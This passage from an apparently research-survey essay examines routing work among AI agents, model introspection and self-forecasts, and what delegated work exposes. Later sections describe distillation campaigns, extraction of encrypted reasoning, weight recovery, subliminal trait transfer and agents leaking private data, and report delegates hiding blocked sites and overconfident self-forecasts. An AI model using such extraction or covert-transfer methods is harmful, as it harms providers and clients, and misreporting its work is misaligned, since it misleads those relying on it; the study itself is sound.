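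The exact location of the threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on a fitted effect of team size whose 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. With the other coefficient fixed, that interval puts the threshold anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law.

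The threshold also doesn't show how much detail a profile needs, because the experiment varied how agents worked together, not what they knew about one another. A weak agent handing its work to a much stronger one is also a different situation from an agent joining a team of equals.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured what a hand-off costs when there is no difference in ability to exploit. Their delegator and delegates were copies of the same model. The task was to look up several facts, such as the publication years of five books, and only the delegates could search the web. They tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on facts from before and after the models' training data ended:

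| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without web search | 53% | 1% |
| One model with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Delegation optional | 74% | 64% |
| Delegation forced | 77% | 66% |

When tasks involved newer facts, delegation lowered scores by about ten points. Delegators often added false details to their requests. One assumed that *The Calamity Club*, a new book, was a film and asked its delegate for the film's release year. Delegates failed to mention that a website had blocked them, so delegators sent them back to the same site. Some delegators rejected correct answers that conflicted with their own memories.

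A better profile of the delegate would not prevent the first two failures, and might not prevent the third. These losses belong in the overhead term of the routing rule. If a hand-off lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, the delegate must be more than ten points better than the delegator to be worth using, even if it is free.

### How little a routing table holds

Suppose a delegator turns the seven-skill profiles into a finished routing table that names the best of the 11 agents for each skill. There are 11⁷, or about 19.5 million, possible tables. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, so a table holds at most

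7 × log₂ 11 ≈ 24 bits.

A single routing table that ignores the stakes of a task holds at most about 24 bits, the same as three characters of plain text. If the best agent also depends on the stakes, separate tables for low, medium and high stakes would hold at most 73 bits in total.

The profiles behind the table are larger but still small. Seven success rates for each of 11 agents make 77 numbers, which take up to 513 bits if the delegator rounds them to whole percentages. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records whether each model passes 12 test questions in each of four areas, which takes 48 bits per model, or 528 for 11 models. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) adds costs and short notes on strengths and recurring failures to its success rates, so its profiles can be much larger.

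A 24-bit table can't hold a database of old contract disputes, so anyone who saw only the finished table would learn very little of what the agents know. The delegator may learn far more while building the profiles.

Tests with newer models suggest that such small tables can still be useful. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The questions covered seven task types, such as mathematics, coding and tool calls, each in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times.

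The best single model answered 245 questions. For another 29, at least one other model had the answer. The size of each table below follows from Lee's 14 models, with log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits per entry:

| What the table lists | Maximum size | Extra questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 4 bits | 0 |
| One model per type of task | 27 bits | 21 |
| One model per type of task and language | 80 bits | 23 |
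| One model per question, picked in hindsight | 1,119 bits | 29 |

The table by type of task captures 72% of the possible gain, and tripling its size raises the number of questions answered by only two. The version that Lee adopted answered 262 questions, four fewer than the most accurate table of the same size, at a cost of $3.33. The best single model answered 245 for $7.69.

But Lee chose the table's entries and tested them on the same questions, which makes the table look better than it is. As an extreme case, imagine 14 equally good models, each with an independent 85% chance of answering any question correctly. Picking the best model for each type of task after seeing the results would still seem to gain about 16 questions over the best single model. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so luck probably explains less of Lee's result, but measuring how much would require new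 questions. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the table may have matched models to the style of a test instead of to a skill. The repeat run changed 5.37% of the marks even though its settings were identical.

On other benchmarks, a more detailed capability model could help more. When Li and colleagues tested 20 small models, choosing the best model for each dataset achieved only 22% of the gain over the best single model that perfect hindsight on every question would have given. Part of the difference may be that Lee's models were stronger, which left fewer questions where the choice of model mattered, and that Lee required two correct answers, which removed some lucky guesses.

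Lu and colleagues found that most of the remaining gap between routers and choosing the best model for each question in hindsight comes from questions that few models can answer. In their five benchmarks, these questions made up between 9% and 43% of the total but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Routers tended to send them to models with high average scores, although the models that could answer them were spread more evenly across the pool. More detailed profiles would have to improve routing on these questions to close most of the gap, and nobody has yet shown that a delegator can recognise in advance which model will succeed.

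How a capability model divides tasks may matter more than how many entries it has. In Qiao's software test, a table that names one of two agents for each of two kinds of problem holds only two bits. Yet the agents fixed more problems with separate rates for the two kinds than with one rate per skill. The seven skills in *DecisionBench* take up more space but may divide the work less usefully.

### An experiment to settle the dispute

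A decisive experiment would vary the detail of the profiles while requiring every delegator to hand over its work. This would avoid the main weakness of *DecisionBench*, where most tasks never reached a delegate. Forced delegation would also introduce the losses that Stojanovska and colleagues found, so every condition should use the same prewritten subtasks, with the delegator choosing only who receives each one.

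1. **Collect results.** Run every agent several times on every subtask, so that the researchers can score any choice and separate lasting differences from luck. Use some subtasks to build profiles and keep the rest for the test.
2. **Vary the detail.** Give delegators only names, then one success rate per agent, then rates by skill, then rates by skill and kind of task, and finally the full results on similar subtasks.
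3. **Compare users of the profiles.** Give each profile to a language model and to a short program that applies the routing rule. Repeat the test with the agents' names hidden to measure preference for a vendor.
4. **Measure the hand-off.** Let the delegator do the same subtasks alone, and in a further round let it choose whether to delegate.

If the program did no better with detailed profiles than with success rates for each skill, coarse profiles would be enough for those agents and tasks. If detail helped the program but not the language model, the language model would need to use the profiles better. If detail helped neither, and other agents reliably succeeded where the chosen ones failed, the delegator would need a different kind of information, such as the start of an agent's attempt or the agent's own estimate of its chances.

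The experiment would have to be larger than *DecisionBench*. Suppose two profiles lead to different outcomes on 10% of subtasks. To detect a two-percentage-point difference in overall success rate, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need about 2,000 test subtasks, compared with the 425 tasks that Gao and colleagues used.

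## Whether agents know more about themselves than observers can learn

If profiles don't show which agent will succeed on a difficult task, the delegator can ask each candidate to estimate its own chances. An agent's estimate can be more accurate than a well-informed observer's only if the agent has privileged access to facts about itself that nobody could learn by watching it. If it has no such access, the delegator wouldn't need its self-assessment, given a long enough record of the agent and its private information, such as its workload.

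### Comparing a model with an observer

To test for privileged access, researchers train two models to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples, then ask both new questions about the first model. If the first model does better, and the second does better when the roles are reversed, the first is probably using information that the examples don't contain.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on answers the models had not yet given. A model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" had to give "u" as the second letter of its answer, without writing the answer first. Models also had to predict whether their next number in a sequence would be even, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples, then tested it on sets of prompts they had left out of the training.

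Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

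The models' forecasts also reflected how likely their different answers were, although the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast would give a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On a test of this kind, training Llama on its own answers cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while an observer trained on the same examples reduced the error only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other questions.

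In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. This is encouraging for delegators, since the models they use may be updated without notice.

But these abilities had to be trained. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, the models could not predict the length of their responses, the main character of a story they would write or the tone of a film review. They had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in when a user challenged an answer. Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted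 Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes these predictions by simulating itself, working out internally what it would write and then reading off the second letter. That would explain the failures on long responses, because a model can't compute a whole story in the single step it has before answering.

### Guessing the temperature

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models had no advantage in judging their own temperature, the setting that controls how random each word choice is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when they had been asked for a factual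 one, whatever the real setting was.

The researchers then asked every model to judge sentences written by all four models. The models did no better than chance on their own sentences, and no better on their own than on other models' sentences. Because every model failed, the test is weak evidence about privileged access in general. Temperature is also an odd thing to ask about, because the network never receives the number. The software applies it after the network has calculated its word probabilities. A model could still infer the temperature by checking whether its sentence contained words to which it had given low probabilities, but these models apparently didn't.

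Song and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of introspection that suits delegators. A model introspects only if its report is more reliable than what a third party could learn with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who reads a thermometer learns nothing about their temperature that a nurse couldn't learn the same way. By this standard, a model's prediction of the second letter of its own answer has little value to anyone who can run the model, since getting the answer takes about as much computation as getting the prediction.

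Checking a 300-page contract, by contrast, may take B an hour, while a forecast takes seconds. A self-forecast would save the delegator the most time on tasks like this, but self-prediction failed on long outputs in the experiments of Binder and colleagues.

### Models that explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested access to a model's inner workings as well as to its answers. In work they first released in November 2025, they trained models on three kinds of question:

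- **Features.** What sort of text activates a certain pattern inside the network? The answer might be "city names".
- **Replaced activations.** If researchers swap part of the network's internal state for the state it has on another sentence, how does its answer change?
- **Removed hints.** If a multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: B", would the model's answer change without the hint?

On the second and third kinds, Qwen3-8B explained itself better than Llama-3.1-8B explained it after the same training. Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of replacing an activation 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama, and the exact result of removing a hint 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B's rates were 5.0% and 8.9%.

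For features, the researchers used five models to explain Llama-3.1-8B and had a language model grade the explanations from 0 to 100. They also measured how well each model described the network's full internal state on ordinary text, a kind of question that the training hadn't covered:

| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Full internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
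| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B did better than the larger model, so greater capability wasn't enough. But the earlier version did as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so whatever helped was not unique to the model being explained. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar internal states. The larger model's scores support this. On full internal states, it scored 33.8 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate Llama-3.1-8B's states into the larger model's format, and 12.6 when that layer started untrained.

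The observers in this test also received the internal state they had to explain, which a client of a closed commercial agent never would. The result therefore shows which models best interpret such states when they have access to them. For a delegator, it suggests that a model closely related to an agent may be a good observer of it. In MetaCogAgent, all three agents were copies of GPT-4, so any of them might have rated another agent's chances of success as well as that agent could.

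Self-explanation also took less training data. With 0.8% of the data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own. Even an observer that eventually catches up may need a much longer record to do so.

### Effects of changing a prompt

The hint test involves one planted clue and one letter as the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a broader version of the question about behaviour from real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function in a user's program and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

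The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a particular behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 questions about themselves, and separate copies of each on the same number of questions about the other model. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per model, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. If accuracy was around 75%, a test of that size would probably have revealed a five-point gap. Li and colleagues had found that Qwen3-8B scored 87.0 and Llama 70.5 on the yes-or-no part of the hint test.

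All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the conversation but was not trained on the model in question. So on these questions, a capable reader with no record of the model could do about as well as the model itself did after training on more than 20,000 examples.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used the same two model families. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues found no advantage in a similar test with GPT-4o and Llama. They also suggest that varied questions may need more training data. A model may have to learn how it usually behaves before it can use any inside information, and an observer can learn that usual behaviour too.

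### Accurate reports that bypass the inside

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training often produces self-reports that don't depend on the state they describe. They are like a driver's estimate of the fuel in the tank based on the distance driven. The estimate is usually about right, but it won't change if someone siphons off half the fuel overnight, because the driver never looked at the gauge.

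Researchers trained eight language models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. The reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then replaced the real value with a random one while the model was running. For many neurons in the later layers, the reports did not track the new value at all, because the models had learned to estimate a neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it. The reports tracked the new value only for some signals in early layers, with correlations of up to 0.86.

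To address this, the researchers also replaced values during training and taught the model to report the replacement. This made the reports follow the real signal much more closely. It also improved them on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, where the guesses had worked less well. But the skill didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of training.

Tang and colleagues did not compare the models with outside observers or study forecasts of success, but their result suggests how an agent could forecast well without privileged access. If B learns from its own results that long contracts go badly, it can forecast failure from the page count, and so can a client. If B's database then stops working, B's forecast may stay the same even though only B could notice the fault.

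### Why the results differ

The positive results mostly concern short answers, such as a word, a number or the letter of an option, which a model may be able to compute internally before reporting on them. Karvonen and colleagues mostly studied behaviour in whole responses, often to long prompts. A model would have to simulate far more text to predict that behaviour.

The questions also differed in how much an outsider could work out. A general understanding of language models doesn't help an observer predict the second letter of Llama's next answer, which depends on arbitrary habits, but a good reader can spot a misleading name in a program. Karvonen and colleagues made their test questions more like the program example by filtering out unstable behaviour, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Self-simulation might help most with such unstable behaviour,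 although they report that their main conclusions hold without the filters.

These differences don't explain everything. Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage when they tested whether hints or challenges would sway a model, while Li and colleagues found a large one with hints. The experiments used different models and training, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. A delegator therefore can't assume that an agent has privileged access, and needs evidence specifically about the agent's forecasts of its own success.

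### Forecasts of success before an attempt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The Claude models became less overconfident over successive versions, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

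Most of the models still predicted, to some extent, which tasks they would solve. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Most models scored above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Most Claude models scored below several of the Llama and GPT models, even though Claude was the family that was becoming less overconfident.

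For routing, an agent's ability to tell which tasks it is more likely to complete matters more than its calibration. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence on tasks it completes 70% of the time, and 80% on tasks it completes 30% of the time. It is badly overconfident, but a delegator that has noticed the pattern can convert each report to the true success rate. An agent that reports 50% on every task and completes half of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a delegator decide which tasks to give it.

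Newer models are still overconfident on longer work. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models forecast their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. Overconfidence here is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

| Model | TBLite | TB2.1 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

A delegator that believed these forecasts could lose money. For the contract worth 10, with a fee of 1 and a fallback worth 5, an agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success appears to be worth 7. If it is as overconfident as Qwen3.5-9B was on TBLite, its real chance is about 42% and it is worth 3.2, which is 1.8 less than the fallback. With GLM-5.2's overconfidence, its real chance would be about 67% and it would still be worth hiring, at 5.7.

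The errors were fairly stable, though. If a delegator measured each model's overconfidence on TBLite and subtracted it from the forecasts on TB2.1, the average forecast would be only 2 or 3 points too high. The correction has to come from an outside record, and it fixes only the average, so it doesn't help if an agent gives its highest forecasts to the wrong tasks.

Forecasts of a model's performance seem to be less useful for whole types of task than for single cases. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studied tasks in which models estimate probabilities, and found that models' ratings of their own skill from a task description were a comparatively unreliable guide to how well they did. Performance varied widely even between tasks built from the same dataset, so subject expertise didn't explain it. Agent cards describe skills in similarly general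 terms, so they may be unreliable too. On single cases, the models' answers often did contain a useful signal, because more extreme estimates were more accurate.

How well a model's self-reports predict its success also depends on the question. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) drew on psychology about how people assess challenges and asked 12 models about such things as the effort a task required and their ability to do it. Across 38 tasks, reported effort and ability predicted correct answers better than reported confidence did, especially for open-source models and harder tasks. A delegator that asks only "How confident are you?" may therefore underestimate how much a model can report about its chances. But an observer can also judge how much effort a task requires, so these better predictions don't show that the model has privileged access.

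### Outside forecasts of the same success

Few studies have compared a model's forecast of its own success with an observer's. Binder and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, which found mixed but generally positive evidence that models of roughly GPT-3's ability can predict their own success better than an observer can.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. The researchers trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The two models were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's success.

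But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model's forecasts. Two predictors that barely beat a constant guess, or don't beat it at all, will look equal whether or not one has inside information. The researchers' other tests give more support to the conclusion that models lack self-knowledge, since they found similar patterns in other model families and in models without special training.

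When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it gets 83.5% of the questions right. An observer that knows the correct answer can judge another model's answer without knowing how that model works.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past answers of eight models. On MMLU, it was better at telling Llama3-70B's correct answers from its wrong ones than Llama's own confidence was, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. It was also better calibrated than Qwen3-32B's own confidence, although it had not been trained on that model's answers. The average gap between confidence and success rate was 2.9 points for the small model and 7.3 for Qwen3-32B.

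This comparison favours the observer, which had trained on thousands of marked answers, while the larger models had not been trained to judge themselves. The observer also judged finished answers, which is too late for routing, but a delegator could use such a model to decide whether to accept B's work or have someone else repeat it. The observer was less dependable on other kinds of question. On a new dataset, it needed marked answers to about 5% of the questions before it was as well calibrated as a predictor trained on that dataset.

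Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that tests like these hide real self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An observer that could estimate only its own chances of success would therefore predict the other model's success quite well.

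Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, rather than asking the models for forecasts. Each probe used a model's internal state after it had read the question but before it answered. For example, one probe predicted Llama-3.1-8B's success from Llama's own state, and another predicted it from Qwen2.5-7B's state. Over all questions, a model's own state gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own state predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's state did, for all three models tested. In mathematics, a model's own state gave no advantage even on questions where the two models differed in this way.

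The researchers think the difference comes from memory. Models differ in which facts they have stored, and a model's internal state may show whether it has found a particular fact. The difficulty of a mathematical problem is easier to judge from the problem itself.

The questions on which models differ are also the ones that matter for routing. If every candidate would succeed or every candidate would fail, the delegator can choose the cheapest. An advantage confined to questions where the candidates differ could therefore be valuable, even if it barely affects the average over all questions.

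However, a real observer may be at less of a disadvantage than the 5% implies. The probe on Qwen's state was trained on all the questions, where signs that Qwen would succeed usually meant that Llama would too. On the questions where the two models differed, those signs predicted the wrong outcome for Llama. A delegator with a good record of where Llama and Qwen differ might avoid that error.

A probe also shows only that the information is inside the model, not that the model can report it. Anyone with access to the internal state can train a probe. B's owner could run one on each incoming contract and send clients the forecast without revealing anything else about B. A client without access to B's internal state would find the forecast as hard to check as any other self-report.

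### The missing test

None of these studies tests what a delegator most needs to know, which is whether an agent's forecast beats a good outside profile on the same unfamiliar, lengthy tasks. A direct test would collect several forecasts for each task before the agent began and compare them in pairs:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The agent, after training on its own record, against an outside model trained on the same record | Whether the agent has privileged access that helps it forecast success |
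| The agent, with no special training, against its success rate on that type of task | Whether asking is better than counting |
| The outside model with the agent's forecast against the same model without it | Whether the forecast adds anything to the record |

The last comparison matters most in practice, since a delegator can both ask the agent and keep records. Even if an agent's forecast is worse than the observer's, it could improve the observer's forecast by predicting failures that the observer misses.

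The agent and the observer would need the same facts about workload and tools, or the results wouldn't distinguish private information from privileged access. The agent's pay also couldn't reward it for exaggerating its forecast. At least one observer should be closely related to the agent, because of the results with the Llama models, and at least one should be unrelated. The tasks should include kinds the record doesn't cover, where past behaviour may not show what the agent believes.

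The researchers could score the forecasts by applying the routing rule to each one and counting how often it leads to the better decision. Average accuracy would be a poor measure, as the MMLU results show. Suppose the agent's forecast and the observer's lead to different decisions on 10% of tasks, and the agent's leads to the better one in 60% of those cases. To detect that advantage at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, the researchers would need about 190 disagreements, and so about 1,900 tasks.

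Experimenters could also replace the agent's underlying model halfway through the experiment without telling the observer. Binder and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its predictions of that behaviour partly changed to match, but they tested only short answers. If an agent's forecasts of success also fell when an update made it worse, a delegator would get a warning before the agent failed any tasks.

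## What delegated work gives away in practice

Delegators build profiles and outside forecasts from a delegate's past work, which contains far more information than the finished profile. Suppose B, the contract checker, has reviewed 1,000 contracts for a client, who records only that 700 reviews were good. That count could be any number from 0 to 1,000, so it holds about ten bits. A list showing which reviews were good holds at most 1,000 bits. If B's reports average 2,000 words, they total two million words and show which clauses B flags and what it objects to in each.

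A finished routing table for 11 agents holds at most 24 bits, but whoever compiled it may still have the reports used to make it. Most learned routers need only the text of past tasks and a mark for each attempt, but BoundaryRouter stores the answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that better routing may require seeing the start of a model's attempt.

The client receives B's reports because it pays for them. It could use them to train a copy of B, probe B for parts of its system, or come across facts that B or another client wanted to keep confidential. Whether ordinary delegation exposes an agent depends on how much work each of these takes.

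### Copying an ability

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. In the same post, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges by the three companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

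That was in February. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for later campaigns. The daily averages below follow from its totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
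| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic made these counts and attributions itself, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected claims of this kind.

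Few clients work on anything like this scale. One that sent B 1,000 contracts a day would need more than 400 years to collect 151 million reports. But Google has described a much smaller campaign, of just over 100,000 prompts, that apparently aimed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. A client sending 1,000 contracts a day would reach that number in a little over three months. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and reduced the risk to Gemini's reasoning.

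The size of a campaign also doesn't show how many examples it takes to copy a model. Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no number. In the 2025 paper *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on only 1,000 questions paired with a Gemini model's reasoning and answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 8 to 15.

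The researchers had picked those 1,000 questions from about 59,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. When they picked 1,000 at random, the model solved 11 problems. A client's past tasks are more like the random set, because the client sends B whatever contracts come in. The student also probably knew most of the mathematics already, so the examples may mainly have taught it to reason at greater length, but they could not have given it a database of old contract disputes.

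### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers want a model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers, more than its answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic describing transcripts of this reasoning as the most valuable data for distillation. Providers therefore encrypt the reasoning or show users only a summary.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on how much this helps. OpenAI trained students from the same starting model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some students received the teacher's exact reasoning, while others received what users normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools.

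The students with the exact reasoning usually did better at first, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After OpenAI trained the students further with reinforcement learning, those with the exact reasoning were ahead only with the most computing power tested, and the others did better with less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit how much dangerous ability a student acquires.

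Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They object that tests of such defences usually stop right after distillation, although a real copier would keep training. Some defences that looked effective at that point failed after reinforcement learning. Using data that is easy to get from current commercial models, they improved their student models' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that recover the full hidden reasoning. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

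Both results suggest that a copier who can train the student further loses little by seeing only summaries. They concern general skills such as programming, where the student can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning would help less with reviewing supply contracts, because nobody can quickly check whether the student has missed an error.

### When the copier is a router

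Copying a model and delegating work to it can be the same activity. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot has denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

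If Anthropic's account is right, those requests were real tasks from people who wanted answers, and no customer needed to send many. A router that serves thousands of clients can therefore collect as many answers in days as a single client might not collect in years. A limit based on how much work an ordinary client sends won't protect a delegate whose clients all come through the same router.

### Traits hidden in unrelated outputs

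A student can also pick up traits that its training examples don't seem to contain. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing any output that wasn't a plain list, they trained a student, a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

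The effect mostly disappeared when the student and teacher started from different weights. The researchers also proved that if the two start from the same weights and the teacher takes only one small training step, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student in the same direction, or at worst leaves it where it was.

Nobody reading the lists would have learned about the owls, and a filter for words about birds would have removed nothing. B would face this risk if its owner had built it on an open model, because a competitor could start from the same weights. The competitor would run a risk too, because if a supplier had bribed B's owner to make B overlook certain clauses, a student model it trained on B's reports might inherit the bias, even from reports on contracts without those clauses.

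But the students in these experiments picked up preferences and general tendencies, which is not evidence that a list of numbers could carry the names in B's database.

### Recovering parts of the system

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, from the models' answers, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They also found the exact width of the network behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack did not reveal any other layers. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make it harder.

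More recent work has recovered reasoning instead of weights. According to Tom's Hardware, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper from August 2026, reports that researchers obtained the plain text of reasoning that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had encrypted. The researchers could no longer repeat the attacks after they reported the problem. OpenAI also found about 16,000 requests in July from more than 4,000 users trying to extract its models' reasoning. It linked some of the people involved to Moonshot but did not say how many requests had succeeded.

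A model's written reasoning can reveal what its answer leaves out, though it records only one task and contains no part of the network. B might flag a clause that limits liability in its report, but mention the court ruling behind the warning only in its reasoning. A competitor who read that reasoning would have some evidence of why B flags such clauses, which B's behaviour alone may never show. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

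A client is unlikely to recover weights or encrypted reasoning without looking for a flaw, which the provider can fix. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of attacks on reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, an attacker would need an average of 500 attempts for one success, compared with about two before. OpenAI used its own attacks in these tests, and somebody else may find a better one.

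### Leaks between cooperating agents

A confidential fact can leak in a single message, even if nobody is trying to extract it. *AgentLeak* (2026) measured such leaks in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. It compared agents that worked alone with teams in which a coordinator gave work to other agents, using five models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Where the leak occurred | Agent working alone | Team |
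|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Final answer or internal channels | – | 68.9% |

Teams leaked less in their final answers, but private data also passed through internal channels such as the messages between agents. If the 68.9% counts every run with a leak in at least one place, then at least 41.7% of runs leaked only through internal channels, which a check of the final answer would miss. These leaks matter less if one company owns all the agents, but when the agents have different owners, a message between them has already left the company that sent it.

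Even at the lowest of these rates, a secret that came up often would soon leak. If a client sends a team ten tasks that involve the same secret, and each final answer has an independent 27.2% chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak is 96%. Newer models may do better than the five tested, all of which their makers have since replaced, and the scenarios deliberately made private data easy to access.

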